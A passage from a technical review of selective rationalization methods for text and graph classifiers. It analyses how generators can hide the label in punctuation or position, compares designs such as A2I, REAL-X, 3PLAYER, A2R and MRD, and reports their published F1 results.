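plus the usual penalties on the generator's mask. The first term is the ordinary RNP loss. The second is the correction, which compares the predictor's output with an even split. If the predictor gives a lone full stop a 0.9 probability of being positive, the second term is 1.20 nats. At a probability of 0.5 it reaches its minimum of 0.69.

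With n classes, the target for each is 1/n. This even split is used in place of the class frequencies in the data, so it is the right target for a trivial pattern only if the classes are equally common. The text training sets are balanced in this way. Beer appearance, for example, has 16,891 reviews in each class.

### One round of training

Each batch of reviews goes through four steps:

1. The generator selects Z from each review, and the attacker selects Z_A.
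2. The program makes a copy of Z_A that blocks gradients, so nothing computed from the copy can change the attacker.
3. The predictor classifies Z and the copy, and the generator and predictor update on the combined loss.
4. With those two networks fixed, the predictor classifies the original Z_A, and the attacker updates to make the wrong class more probable.

| Part of the loss | Generator | Predictor | Attacker |
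|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class from Z | Updates | Updates | Fixed |
| Even split from the copy of Z_A | Fixed | Updates | Fixed |
| Wrong class from Z_A | Fixed | Fixed | Updates |

Without the blocked copy, the even-split loss would also train the attacker to select neutral text, which would weaken the attack.

The correction affects the generator only indirectly. When the predictor becomes less confident about full stops, the generator's loss for keeping one goes up. FR is an exception. Its generator and predictor share an encoder, so the correction presumably changes part of the generator directly. The attacker is not needed after training.

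### How confident does the predictor remain?

The attacker may select real evidence, such as a complaint in a positive review. A2I would then train the predictor to treat that evidence as neutral. Liu, Niu and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting damage.

Suppose there are n reviews in each class, and a positive phrase occurs in a share P₁ of the positive reviews and P₂ of the negative ones. The generator selects it from every positive review that contains it, and the attacker selects it from every negative review that contains it. If q is the predicted probability that the phrase is positive, the loss is

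L = −nP₁ log q − ½nP₂ [log q + log(1 − q)]

At q = 0.5, raising q lowers the loss, so a predictor that starts out undecided learns to treat the phrase as positive. It stops where the slope is zero:

(P₁ + ½P₂) / q = ½P₂ / (1 − q)

q = 1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂))

The paper assumes that a positive phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so P₁ ≥ P₂. The fraction is then at most a quarter, and q is at least 0.75. Even without that assumption, q can't fall below 0.5, so the correction can weaken the phrase's meaning but not reverse it.

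They expect real reviews to be easier than this model. For example, if a very favourable review contains only mild criticism, the correction may teach the predictor to ignore mild remarks and rely on strong ones.

However, the derivation doesn't use the meaning of the phrase, so the formula also applies to a full stop found in every review. In that case, P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and q is again 0.75.

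| What the generator selects from positive reviews | P₁ | P₂ | Probability of positive after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase found only in positive reviews | Any | 0 | 1 |
| "a lovely ruby colour", with the earlier invented counts | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.975 |
| Praise that also occurs in some negative reviews | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| A full stop | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The predicted class is positive in every row, so a perfect punctuation code would still give perfect accuracy. But the correction would raise its loss from zero to 0.42 bits per review, while the loss for phrases found in only one class would stay at zero.

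In this simple model, the correction therefore raises the loss from selecting trivial patterns but doesn't make them useless. When a review contains no clear evidence, guessing gives a loss of one full bit, so the generator still lowers the loss by signalling the class with punctuation.

We can extend the calculation to a code that is still developing. We now suppose that the attacker runs the code in reverse on all 2,000 reviews.

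| Full stops the generator keeps (positive / negative reviews) | Probability of positive, plain RNP | Probability of positive, A2I | Generator's gain over guessing, plain RNP (bits) | Generator's gain over guessing, A2I (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 400 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 900 / 100 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The correction halves the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. But the generator's gain still grows as the code becomes more complete, so the correction weakens the feedback that builds up a code without eliminating it.

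A larger weight on the correction would weaken it further. The published loss weights its two terms equally. If the correction counted four times as much, the probability for a full stop under a perfect code would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. "A lovely ruby colour" would fall only to 0.91, but the praise that also occurs in negative reviews would fall from 0.875 to 0.71. A larger weight thus also discourages the predictor from using real evidence that occurs in both classes.

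### Attack success after training

If the generator kept using a perfect punctuation code, the predictor would give a full stop a 0.75 probability of being positive. An attacker could then flip every prediction by reversing the code, so the simple model predicts an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Liu, Niu and colleagues measured a rate of about 50 per cent for RNP with A2I, on all three beer aspects and with rationales of about 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the text.

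They conclude that the attacker can find only neutral text, which the predictor classifies more or less at random. The simple model is consistent with this if the generator has stopped using the code. Once the generator no longer selects full stops, only the correction affects the predictor's output on them, and the predicted probability settles at 0.5.

But the attacker in this measurement is the one the predictor trained against. In each round, the predictor trains on the attacker's latest selections before the attacker can respond, so the attacker may always be adapted to an earlier version of the predictor. If the predictor still treats a dash as a positive sign but the attacker has been mostly selecting full stops, the attacker's success rate could be close to 50 per cent even though the dash remains a usable pattern.

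A stricter test would freeze the finished predictor and train new attackers against it from several random starting points until their success rates stopped rising. It should also report the average probability the predictor gives the wrong class, because A2I makes near ties more likely. An average of 0.51 would indicate a near tie, while 0.75 would match the simple model's prediction for a surviving code.

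### Agreement with human annotators

The main experiments use recurrent networks and compare rationale F1 with and without A2I. The table gives the results for rationales of about 10 per cent of the text.

| Task | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
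| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

F1 also rose in every beer test with longer rationales. Across all twelve combinations of task and length, it rose by an average of 5.2 points over RNP and 2.5 over FR. In two cases (beer palate compared with RNP at 10 per cent, and hotel location compared with FR), precision fell, and F1 rose only because the generator kept more text and so recalled more of the marked words.

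When BERT, a pretrained language model, replaced the recurrent networks, adding A2I to FR raised F1 from 26.4 to 33.6 for appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 for aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 for palate. These scores were higher than those listed for three other methods, including CR, the causal method from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*. But the comparison with CR on appearance is uncertain, because Liu, Niu and colleagues list CR's F1 as 28.0, while *Exploring Practical Gaps* lists it as 39.0, which is higher than A2I's 33.6. Both papers attribute their figure to the original CR paper.

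The graph experiments used two artificial datasets, BA2Motifs and GOODMotif. Results are averages over five training runs, each with a different random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Graphs | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs | 36.4 (3.8) | 40.0 (2.5) | 39.6 (5.2) | 42.3 (3.0) |
| GOODMotif | 43.2 (3.6) | 44.6 (2.5) | 44.3 (3.6) | 46.1 (3.9) |

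All four averages rose, but each gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the model without A2I.

Liu, Niu and colleagues also compared their models with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on the class labels. Llama scored 59.8 for beer aroma and 50.4 for palate, well below RNP with A2I at 10 per cent. Plain RNP also beat Llama on both tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the correction.

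### Do the gains hold up over several seeds?

All these text results come from a single seed. The consistent gains across the twelve combinations of task and length are some evidence that the training helps, but nine of the combinations reuse the same three beer datasets, so they aren't twelve independent trials.

*Exploring Practical Gaps*, by some of the same researchers, provides a better check. It compared RNP with an earlier version of A2I over five seeds, using rationales that covered about 15 per cent of the text.

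| Task | RNP F1 | A2I F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 67.1 (1.3) | 0.6 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 (10.4) | 67.6 (2.5) | 1.8 |
| Beer palate | 51.2 (4.0) | 55.8 (4.1) | 4.6 |
| Hotel location | 52.6 (1.9) | 53.1 (2.2) | 0.5 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 (1.4) | 47.1 (1.5) | 0.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 36.5 (0.7) | 0.9 |

The average gain here is about 1.5 points. RNP's score for aroma had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so a gain of three to five points on that task from a single seed could easily be chance. Still, the score rose on all six tasks, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each direction is a coin toss. A2I probably improves agreement with annotators, but by much less than the single-seed results suggest.

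On Hotel service, A2I scored 47.1 in both papers, but its gain over RNP was 13.6 points in one and 0.3 in the other because the RNP scores differed. Liu, Niu and colleagues, who reported the larger gain, copied RNP's score of 33.5 from the *FR* paper instead of training RNP themselves. Rationale length may explain some of the difference, since RNP kept 11.0 per cent of the text in the copied result and 15.3 per cent in the five-seed comparison.

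Methods without an attacker have done as well or better. *Exploring Practical Gaps* proposes one called VER, which randomly swaps some of the selected tokens for unselected ones while the predictor trains. VER beat A2I on all six tasks, by 0.9 to 4.9 points. The comparison may understate what A2I can do, because VER is the paper's own method and the paper tuned the shared settings on RNP, not on A2I.

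*Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes PoRat, a method that periodically freezes the generator and the predictor in turn. The paper doesn't compare PoRat with A2I, but it lists the same hotel scores for RNP and FR as Liu, Niu and colleagues do, so the two papers' results can be compared. Its table also includes DR, an earlier method that gives the two networks different learning rates.

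| Task | FR + A2I | DR | PoRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 57.3 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Hotel service | 47.7 | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 |

The differences on location and service are too small to rank the methods, and PoRat kept somewhat more text on service (13.2 per cent, against 11.5 per cent for FR with A2I). *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* also omits A2I from its baselines. As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a direct test of A2I.

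### Did the correction remove a code?

F1 can rise without any change in how much the generator encodes. If the correction teaches a predictor of appearance to ignore comments on taste, training pushes the generator more strongly toward comments on appearance, which raises F1 even if the generator never encoded anything.

A code can also remain after the correction without lowering F1 much. The beer test reviews are nearly all positive, so a generator could select the right passage from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones with almost no effect on its score. The hotel test sets are balanced, so the same code would lower F1 there, but the gains on those sets were small except where A2I was compared with the copied RNP scores.

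Restricting the attacker to tokens equally common in both classes, this time during training, would help separate these effects, because the correction could no longer teach the predictor to ignore comments on the wrong aspect. If F1 still rose as much as before, that would suggest that trivial patterns had been the main problem. A much smaller gain would point to confusion between aspects.

Applying token counts or EVAL-X to the generator's selections with and without A2I would be a more direct test. If A2I removes codes, the selected punctuation should become less informative about the class, and the gap in cross-entropy between the predictor and the evaluator should narrow. Liu, Niu and colleagues report neither comparison.

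## Which other training designs reduce the problem?

A2I still trains the generator and predictor jointly, so they can adapt to each other and develop a code. More drastic designs stop one network from adapting. Others let both adapt but add a penalty, restrict the predictor, or change the generator's reward.

### A predictor that never trains on the selections

REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor in the same way as the EVAL-X evaluator, on coin-toss masks. The generator then learns to make that predictor as accurate as possible:

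maximise over θ_g: E[ log f_p(Y | M ⊙ X) − λ‖M‖₀ ], where M = f_g(X)

‖M‖₀ is the number of features kept, and λ is the penalty for each one. The generator has the usual objective, but the predictor never trains on the generator's selections. Developers can update the two networks in turn or finish training the predictor before starting on the generator. Jethani and colleagues found that both methods perform similarly.

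Like an ideal EVAL-X evaluator, an ideal predictor of this kind would not favor any label when given only a full stop. Encoding the label in punctuation or position would therefore not help the generator, and it would do better to select a word with even slight sentiment.

On the handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8 per cent with its own predictor and 86.7 per cent with EVAL-X, a drop of about 7 points. The three jointly trained methods dropped by 36 to 85 points. Neither REAL-X's predictor nor EVAL-X had trained on the generator's selections, so a code that the predictor had learned can't explain REAL-X's drop. More likely, the generator found pixels that happened to influence its own predictor, which would be easy if that predictor was unreliable on very short selections.

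EVAL-X is also a lenient test for REAL-X, because REAL-X's generator is trained to score well on a near-copy of EVAL-X. The radiologists' ranking of the chest X-ray selections is more independent. REAL-X came first, with an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next method.

On the artificial data with eleven features, REAL-X always selected the control flow feature, which the joint methods often left out. However, between 2.6 and 10.7 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 per cent for two of the joint methods, INVASE and BASE-X.

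### Encoding in REAL-X

REAL-X can still encode when the limit on selection is tight. Puli and colleagues let it select only one feature in two simulations, where one of five features determined which of two others set the label. On at least 80 per cent of the inputs, REAL-X's selection matched marginal encoding, which shows the feature that sets the label but hides the feature that determines which one does. On the images of cats and dogs, where REAL-X could select one patch in four, its selection always matched marginal encoding.

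Better optimization wouldn't have helped REAL-X, which maximises the score a selection gets from a predictor that doesn't use the selection rule. In the three-coin example, keeping a or b according to the hidden coin c scores −0.44, and Puli and colleagues prove that no other selection of one coin scores higher.

In the same example, adding coin c raises the score from −0.44 to −0.33, so it improves REAL-X's objective only if the penalty for an extra feature is below about 0.12 nats. With a jointly trained predictor, adding c doesn't raise the score at all, because that predictor can already infer c from the choice of coin. REAL-X therefore reduces marginal encoding but doesn't eliminate it.

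Prediction-based encoding also remains possible, because a generator limited to one phrase can still gain by selecting "terrible" when the word describes the reviewer's day.

Puli and colleagues suggest training a generator to maximise STRIPE-X, but leave this for future work. For text, it would require a reliable estimate of ENCODE-METER at every training step.

### Selecting the text before training the predictor

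Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) cut the opposite link in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their pipeline, FRESH, first trains a classifier on full texts. It then ranks the words by their importance to that classifier, for example using attention or gradients, and keeps the top-ranked words. A new classifier, trained only on those words, makes the final prediction.

FRESH does not use the final classifier's errors to train the part that selects the words. This removes the feedback that could turn a chance imbalance in the selections into a full code for the label.

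But the final classifier trains on the selections and their labels, so it can learn any correlation between them. A correlation is likely, because the first classifier has already predicted a class when the pipeline ranks the words, and the pipeline may keep only the words that support that class. A separately trained extractor can do the same, since it also reads the whole text. FRESH is therefore better protected against meaningless tokens than against one-sided selections of meaningful ones.

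### Penalising evidence left outside the rationale

3PLAYER, from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, keeps joint training and adds a predictor that works from the unselected words. With L_p for the ordinary predictor's cross-entropy and L_c for the added predictor's, the generator's loss includes the term

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

This turns the paper's comprehensiveness condition into a penalty, which is zero only if L_c exceeds L_p by at least the margin h. Suppose the full review determines the class and h is 0.5 bits. Under the punctuation code, L_p is 0.47 bits and L_c is close to zero, because nearly the whole review remains, so the penalty is about 0.97 bits. A rationale containing all the evidence would have an L_p near zero and an L_c near one bit, so its penalty would be zero.

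The added predictor receives the gaps as well as the words, so the penalty also discourages position codes, where the gaps reveal the class. The penalty doesn't stop a generator from passing on all the evidence along with a code. When a review has many full stops and commas, a gap doesn't show which symbol is missing, and the ordinary predictor may still rely on the symbol it receives.

The table shows the effect on ordinary RNP and on the label-aware version, whose generator also receives a predicted label.

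| Generator (all figures %) | Precision, 10% of words kept | Recall, 20% of words kept | Appearance sentences: accuracy | Accuracy from the unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 17.8 | 19.8 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| RNP | 86.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| RNP with added predictor | 86.5 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label-aware | 68.4 | 59.6 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label-aware with added predictor | 85.7 | 79.4 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

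The added predictor helped most where degeneration was worst. The comparison with random words greatly strengthens the case that the label-aware version used a code. Removing its selected words left more information about the class than removing random words did (85.8 against 83.1 per cent), yet its predictor was nearly 13 points more accurate than one given random words. Either the selected words contained unusually little evidence or the gaps they left revealed the class, and both would be consistent with a code.

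Accuracy from the leftover words is only an indirect check, though. With 3PLAYER, it stayed above 73 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent when nothing was left over. Reviewers repeat themselves, and a rationale of about eight words can't contain every sign of approval.

People also tried to guess the sentiment from the unselected words, and they presumably couldn't have known any code the selector was using. They were right 63.5 per cent of the time with RNP and 58.0 per cent with the label-aware 3PLAYER. The share who said the words weren't enough to go on rose from 43.5 to 54.0 per cent. By this measure, the label-aware 3PLAYER moved real evidence into the rationale.

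### Keeping the predictor in touch with the full text

A2R, which Yu and colleagues designed to prevent interlocking, adds a second predictor during training. The generator produces one set of attention weights. The second predictor reads every word, scaled by its weight, while the ordinary predictor reads only the parts with the highest weights. The generator learns from the second predictor's error and from a term that measures how far the two predictors disagree. The developer discards the second predictor after training.

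The generator can therefore learn that an unselected sentence is useful, because the second predictor always receives some information from it. The first rows of the table come from the experiments where the predictor was pretrained on first sentences, or where inserted punctuation matched the label. The beer models select whole sentences, so their scores aren't comparable with those for selected words.

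| Beer reviews | RNP F1 | A2R F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 20 epochs on first sentences | 11.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 epochs on first sentences | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 epochs on first sentences | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Aroma, inserted punctuation 80% reliable | 3.4 | 53.2 |
| Palate, inserted punctuation 80% reliable | 0.6 | 43.5 |
| Appearance, normal training | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Aroma, normal training | 65.9 | 70.0 |
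| Palate, normal training | 51.0 | 58.0 |

This is good evidence against interlocking but weak evidence about codes, because the inserted punctuation was a dataset correlation and the main experiments do not test for information in the choice of sentence. In the same comparison, 3PLAYER scored 68.2, 66.7 and 50.3 for the three aspects under normal training, so its control of the leftover text did not consistently improve agreement with annotators.

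A2R may even reward the generator for encoding the class in its selection. The second predictor can predict the class from the full text, and the disagreement term pushes the ordinary predictor to give the same answer from a small selection. A selection that signals the class would make the two agree perfectly. The second predictor also trains together with the generator, so it could learn a signal hidden in the attention weights, although such a signal would help it less.

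Another way to use the full text is to train a predictor on complete reviews, freeze it, and train the generator to select rationales that this predictor also classifies correctly. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. The frozen predictor can't learn a new meaning for a full stop, so selecting only a full stop should do little to improve its predictions. However, it was trained on complete texts and is applied to fragments, so its errors are hard to predict. The ordinary predictor still trains on the selections, so a rationale could contain real words that the frozen predictor classifies correctly, plus a code that the ordinary predictor has learned.

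### One encoder for both networks

In FR, the generator and the predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns text into numbers, and differ only in their final layers. In the FR paper, Liu and colleagues argue that this prevents the predictor from telling uninformative rationales apart. They call a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the review leaves the label's probabilities unchanged. This definition is stricter than independence from the label, and it correctly excludes words like "not".

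They argue that, at the optimum, adding an uninformative token to a review doesn't change the prediction. They infer that it doesn't change the generator's choice among the other words either, and so doesn't change the encoder's output for those words. A full stop and a comma must then both leave the encoder's state unchanged. The predictor uses the same encoder, so it can't distinguish the two symbols.

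Two steps in this argument don't follow, so it doesn't show that FR rules out the punctuation code. The mask can change without changing the prediction, since different selections can lead to the same answer. The encoder output can also change without changing the mask, because the final layer reduces many numbers to a single selection probability, and many different outputs give the same probability. A large enough encoder could record whether to keep a symbol in one part of its output and which symbol it is in another.

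Sharing may still make a code harder to learn in practice. From a negative review of a beer's aroma, RNP selected only a dash, while FR selected a passage beginning "stale cereal grains dominate". This is one example, chosen to illustrate the method. A higher F1 for FR could come from either removing a code or escaping interlocking, so the score would not show which had happened.

### Holding the predictor back

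Liu and colleagues also found that RNP's predictor learns much faster than its generator, so it fits poor early selections before the generator can improve them. They trained RNP with various pairs of learning rates, which set the size of each update. F1 was highest when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the generator's. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DR, a method that uses unequal rates.

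A slower predictor gives the generator more time to try other words, which should help against interlocking. But it doesn't change the objective, so a perfect code is still as good a solution as before. Training may just take longer to reach it.

In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) instead disrupt the signal by adding noise to the rationale between the generator and the predictor. Suppose this noise turns one in ten selected full stops into commas, and one in ten selected commas into full stops. The accuracy of the code in the 2,000 reviews would then fall from 90 to 82 per cent, and its information about the label from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

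A generator that can select 14 tokens could recover most of that loss by repetition. If it kept three copies of the same symbol, the majority would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, and accuracy would rise back to about 88 per cent. Noise can easily break a code that depends on a single token, but a longer code can survive it, as can a phrase of several meaningful words.

### Rewarding what the selection takes away

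Liu and colleagues, in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, drop the goal of predicting the label from the rationale. Their criterion, MRD (maximum remaining discrepancy), looks for the part whose removal changes the answer most:

maximise over Z: D_KL( P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z) )

X₋Z is the review without the rationale. Removing a full stop leaves the evidence intact, so the divergence is zero. If the task is to judge appearance, removing praise for the taste should also make no difference, provided the comments on appearance remain. The criterion therefore treats misleading features and noise alike, whereas mutual information is higher for misleading features.

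The predictor trains on full reviews and on reviews with the rationale removed, but never on the rationale alone. If the generator signalled the class through its mask, the gaps would help the predictor recover the answer, which would work against the generator's objective. Training therefore does not encourage the generator to develop a code based on punctuation or position.

MRD has other weaknesses. If five phrases each reveal the class, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the generator gets little training signal until it removes all five. MRD also uses the idea behind ROAR as a training objective, so it has the same weakness in the three-coin example. The divergence is 0.37 nats whether or not the generator removes coin c along with the coin that counts, so a penalty on each feature kept would favour the selection that hides c.

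MRD also doesn't train a predictor to classify from the rationale. To guarantee that unselected words can't affect the predictor, users have to train another one on the selections, and it could learn any correlation between the generator's choices and the label.

The paper compares methods at matched rationale lengths over five random seeds. The table gives F1 for rationales that cover about 10 per cent of the text, with standard deviations in brackets. NIR is the noise method, and MCD is the method from *D-Separation*.

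| Task | RNP | NIR | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 60.0 (1.2) | 59.2 (1.8) | 63.9 (1.2) | 65.7 (1.1) |
| Beer aroma | 43.5 (21.7) | 57.2 (4.4) | 65.8 (0.8) | 68.1 (1.9) |
| Beer palate | 52.4 (1.2) | 23.1 (18.6) | 53.1 (1.9) | 63.5 (1.9) |
| Hotel location | 51.4 (1.0) | 50.8 (1.0) | 52.7 (2.4) | 54.4 (1.6) |
| Hotel service | 43.1 (0.5) | 43.3 (1.4) | 44.7 (1.3) | 46.3 (1.5) |
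| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 (0.4) | 37.6 (0.6) | 35.9 (0.4) | 36.6 (0.5) |

MRD beat RNP on every task here and in all twelve comparisons with longer rationales. NIR, which uses noise, was less dependable. It beat RNP in 11 of the 18 comparisons, but never on beer palate or hotel location, and some of its scores varied greatly between seeds. RNP's score for aroma is also unstable. One run in five with an F1 near zero would produce roughly that average and spread. If that happened, ordinary training sometimes fails completely.

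These gains don't show that MRD removes codes. The researchers deliberately chose data with spurious correlations, so the generator may have improved mainly by ignoring comments on the wrong aspect. Their main experiments compare the generator's selections only with human annotations.

*Breaking Free from MMI* also replaces the criterion. Its generator is trained to select text whose internal representation in the network has a large norm (length), instead of text that predicts the label. A network's weights respond to some directions in its input much more strongly than to others, so text that the network can use tends to produce a larger norm. A full stop should produce a small norm if the network has learned from full reviews. But if the network also learns from the generator's selections, a full stop that signals the class could become useful to it, and the norm could grow.

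### Classifying from the full text

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* uses a single model for everything. This model, RTP, classifies the complete text and at the same time gives every word a score between 0 and 1 for each class. A second pass tests the scores by fading words out of the text. For a text with one correct class y, the loss is

H_c(Y, f(X)) + H_c(Y, f(rationale only)) + max( f(everything else)_y − α, 0 )

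plus penalties on the length and smoothness of the rationale. The last term is zero once the rest of the text gives the correct class a probability of α or less. Only the word scores learn from the second and third terms. The classifier itself never trains on a rationale, so it can't learn a code, and a lone full stop would fail because the rest of the text would still reveal the class.

However, RTP bases its answer on the whole text, so it loses the guarantee that motivated rationale selectors, which is that only words in the rationale contribute to the answer. RTP also runs its classifier on faded texts, which the classifier was not trained on. The paper acknowledges that adjusting inputs to suit a network often produces meaningless artefacts, and argues that learning from many texts at once reduces them.

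The paper also reports results for several earlier designs retrained on film reviews and on scientific abstracts about invasive species. Token F1 here measures the overlap between the annotated words and an equal number of the highest-scoring words. Comprehensiveness is the deletion score from the perturbation tests, computed for the correct class.

| Method | Films: token F1 | Films: comprehensiveness | Abstracts: token F1 | Abstracts: comprehensiveness |
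|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, as in RNP | 0.508 | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.367 |
| 3PLAYER | 0.465 | 0.354 | 0.286 | 0.472 |
| A2R | 0.486 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.338 |
| A2R with noise | 0.492 | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.408 |
| RTP | 0.544 | 0.851 | 0.416 | 0.697 |

All three modified designs agreed less well with annotators on films than the plain two-player version did, so their advantage in other papers may depend on the dataset, the network or the tuning. RTP leads on the abstracts partly because it produces separate rationales for each class, and some abstracts belong to several classes. Its high comprehensiveness is unsurprising because its training includes a very similar test.

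### Copying a teacher

Dai and Goebel's REKD, published in 2026, trains a small rationale model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). It adds two terms to the usual joint loss. One pulls the student's selection probabilities towards the teacher's, and the other does the same for the predicted classes.

REKD trains a small student model to imitate a teacher in order to improve its accuracy, and a good teacher can guide the student past poor early selections. But if the teacher uses a code, signaling the class through which words it selects, imitation passes the code on. The student's generator learns to make the same selections, and its predictor learns to infer the class from them. REKD's predictor can detect where the gaps are, because it adds position information after the mask has blanked out the unselected parts. Dai and Goebel recommend following a teacher whose rationales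 predict better, but a teacher with a perfect code would also meet that criterion.

### Failures that a new objective doesn't reach

As of December 2026, REAL-X appears to be the only design in this group that researchers have examined with tests built to detect encoding. Researchers have also measured how accurately labels can be predicted from the words 3PLAYER leaves out, and have scored RTP on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The evidence for the other designs is mainly accuracy and agreement with annotators, neither of which can rule out encoding.

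*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2022) objects more generally that being the predictor's only input isn't enough to make a rationale an explanation. The generator is also a neural network, and the selected words don't show why it chose them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and suggest that A2R's attention weights could make the generator easier to interpret, but they don't test the idea.

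The invented film review about Iran shows that the objection applies even when the selected token is meaningful. Under REAL-X, the predictor would give "disappointed" its ordinary meaning, but the generator could still select the word only when it had predicted a negative review from "Iran". 3PLAYER would handle this case better because "Iran" predicts the label in that dataset. Leaving the word out of the rationale would help the added predictor, so training would push the generator to include it. A reader could then see the country's name in the explanation and recognise the bias.
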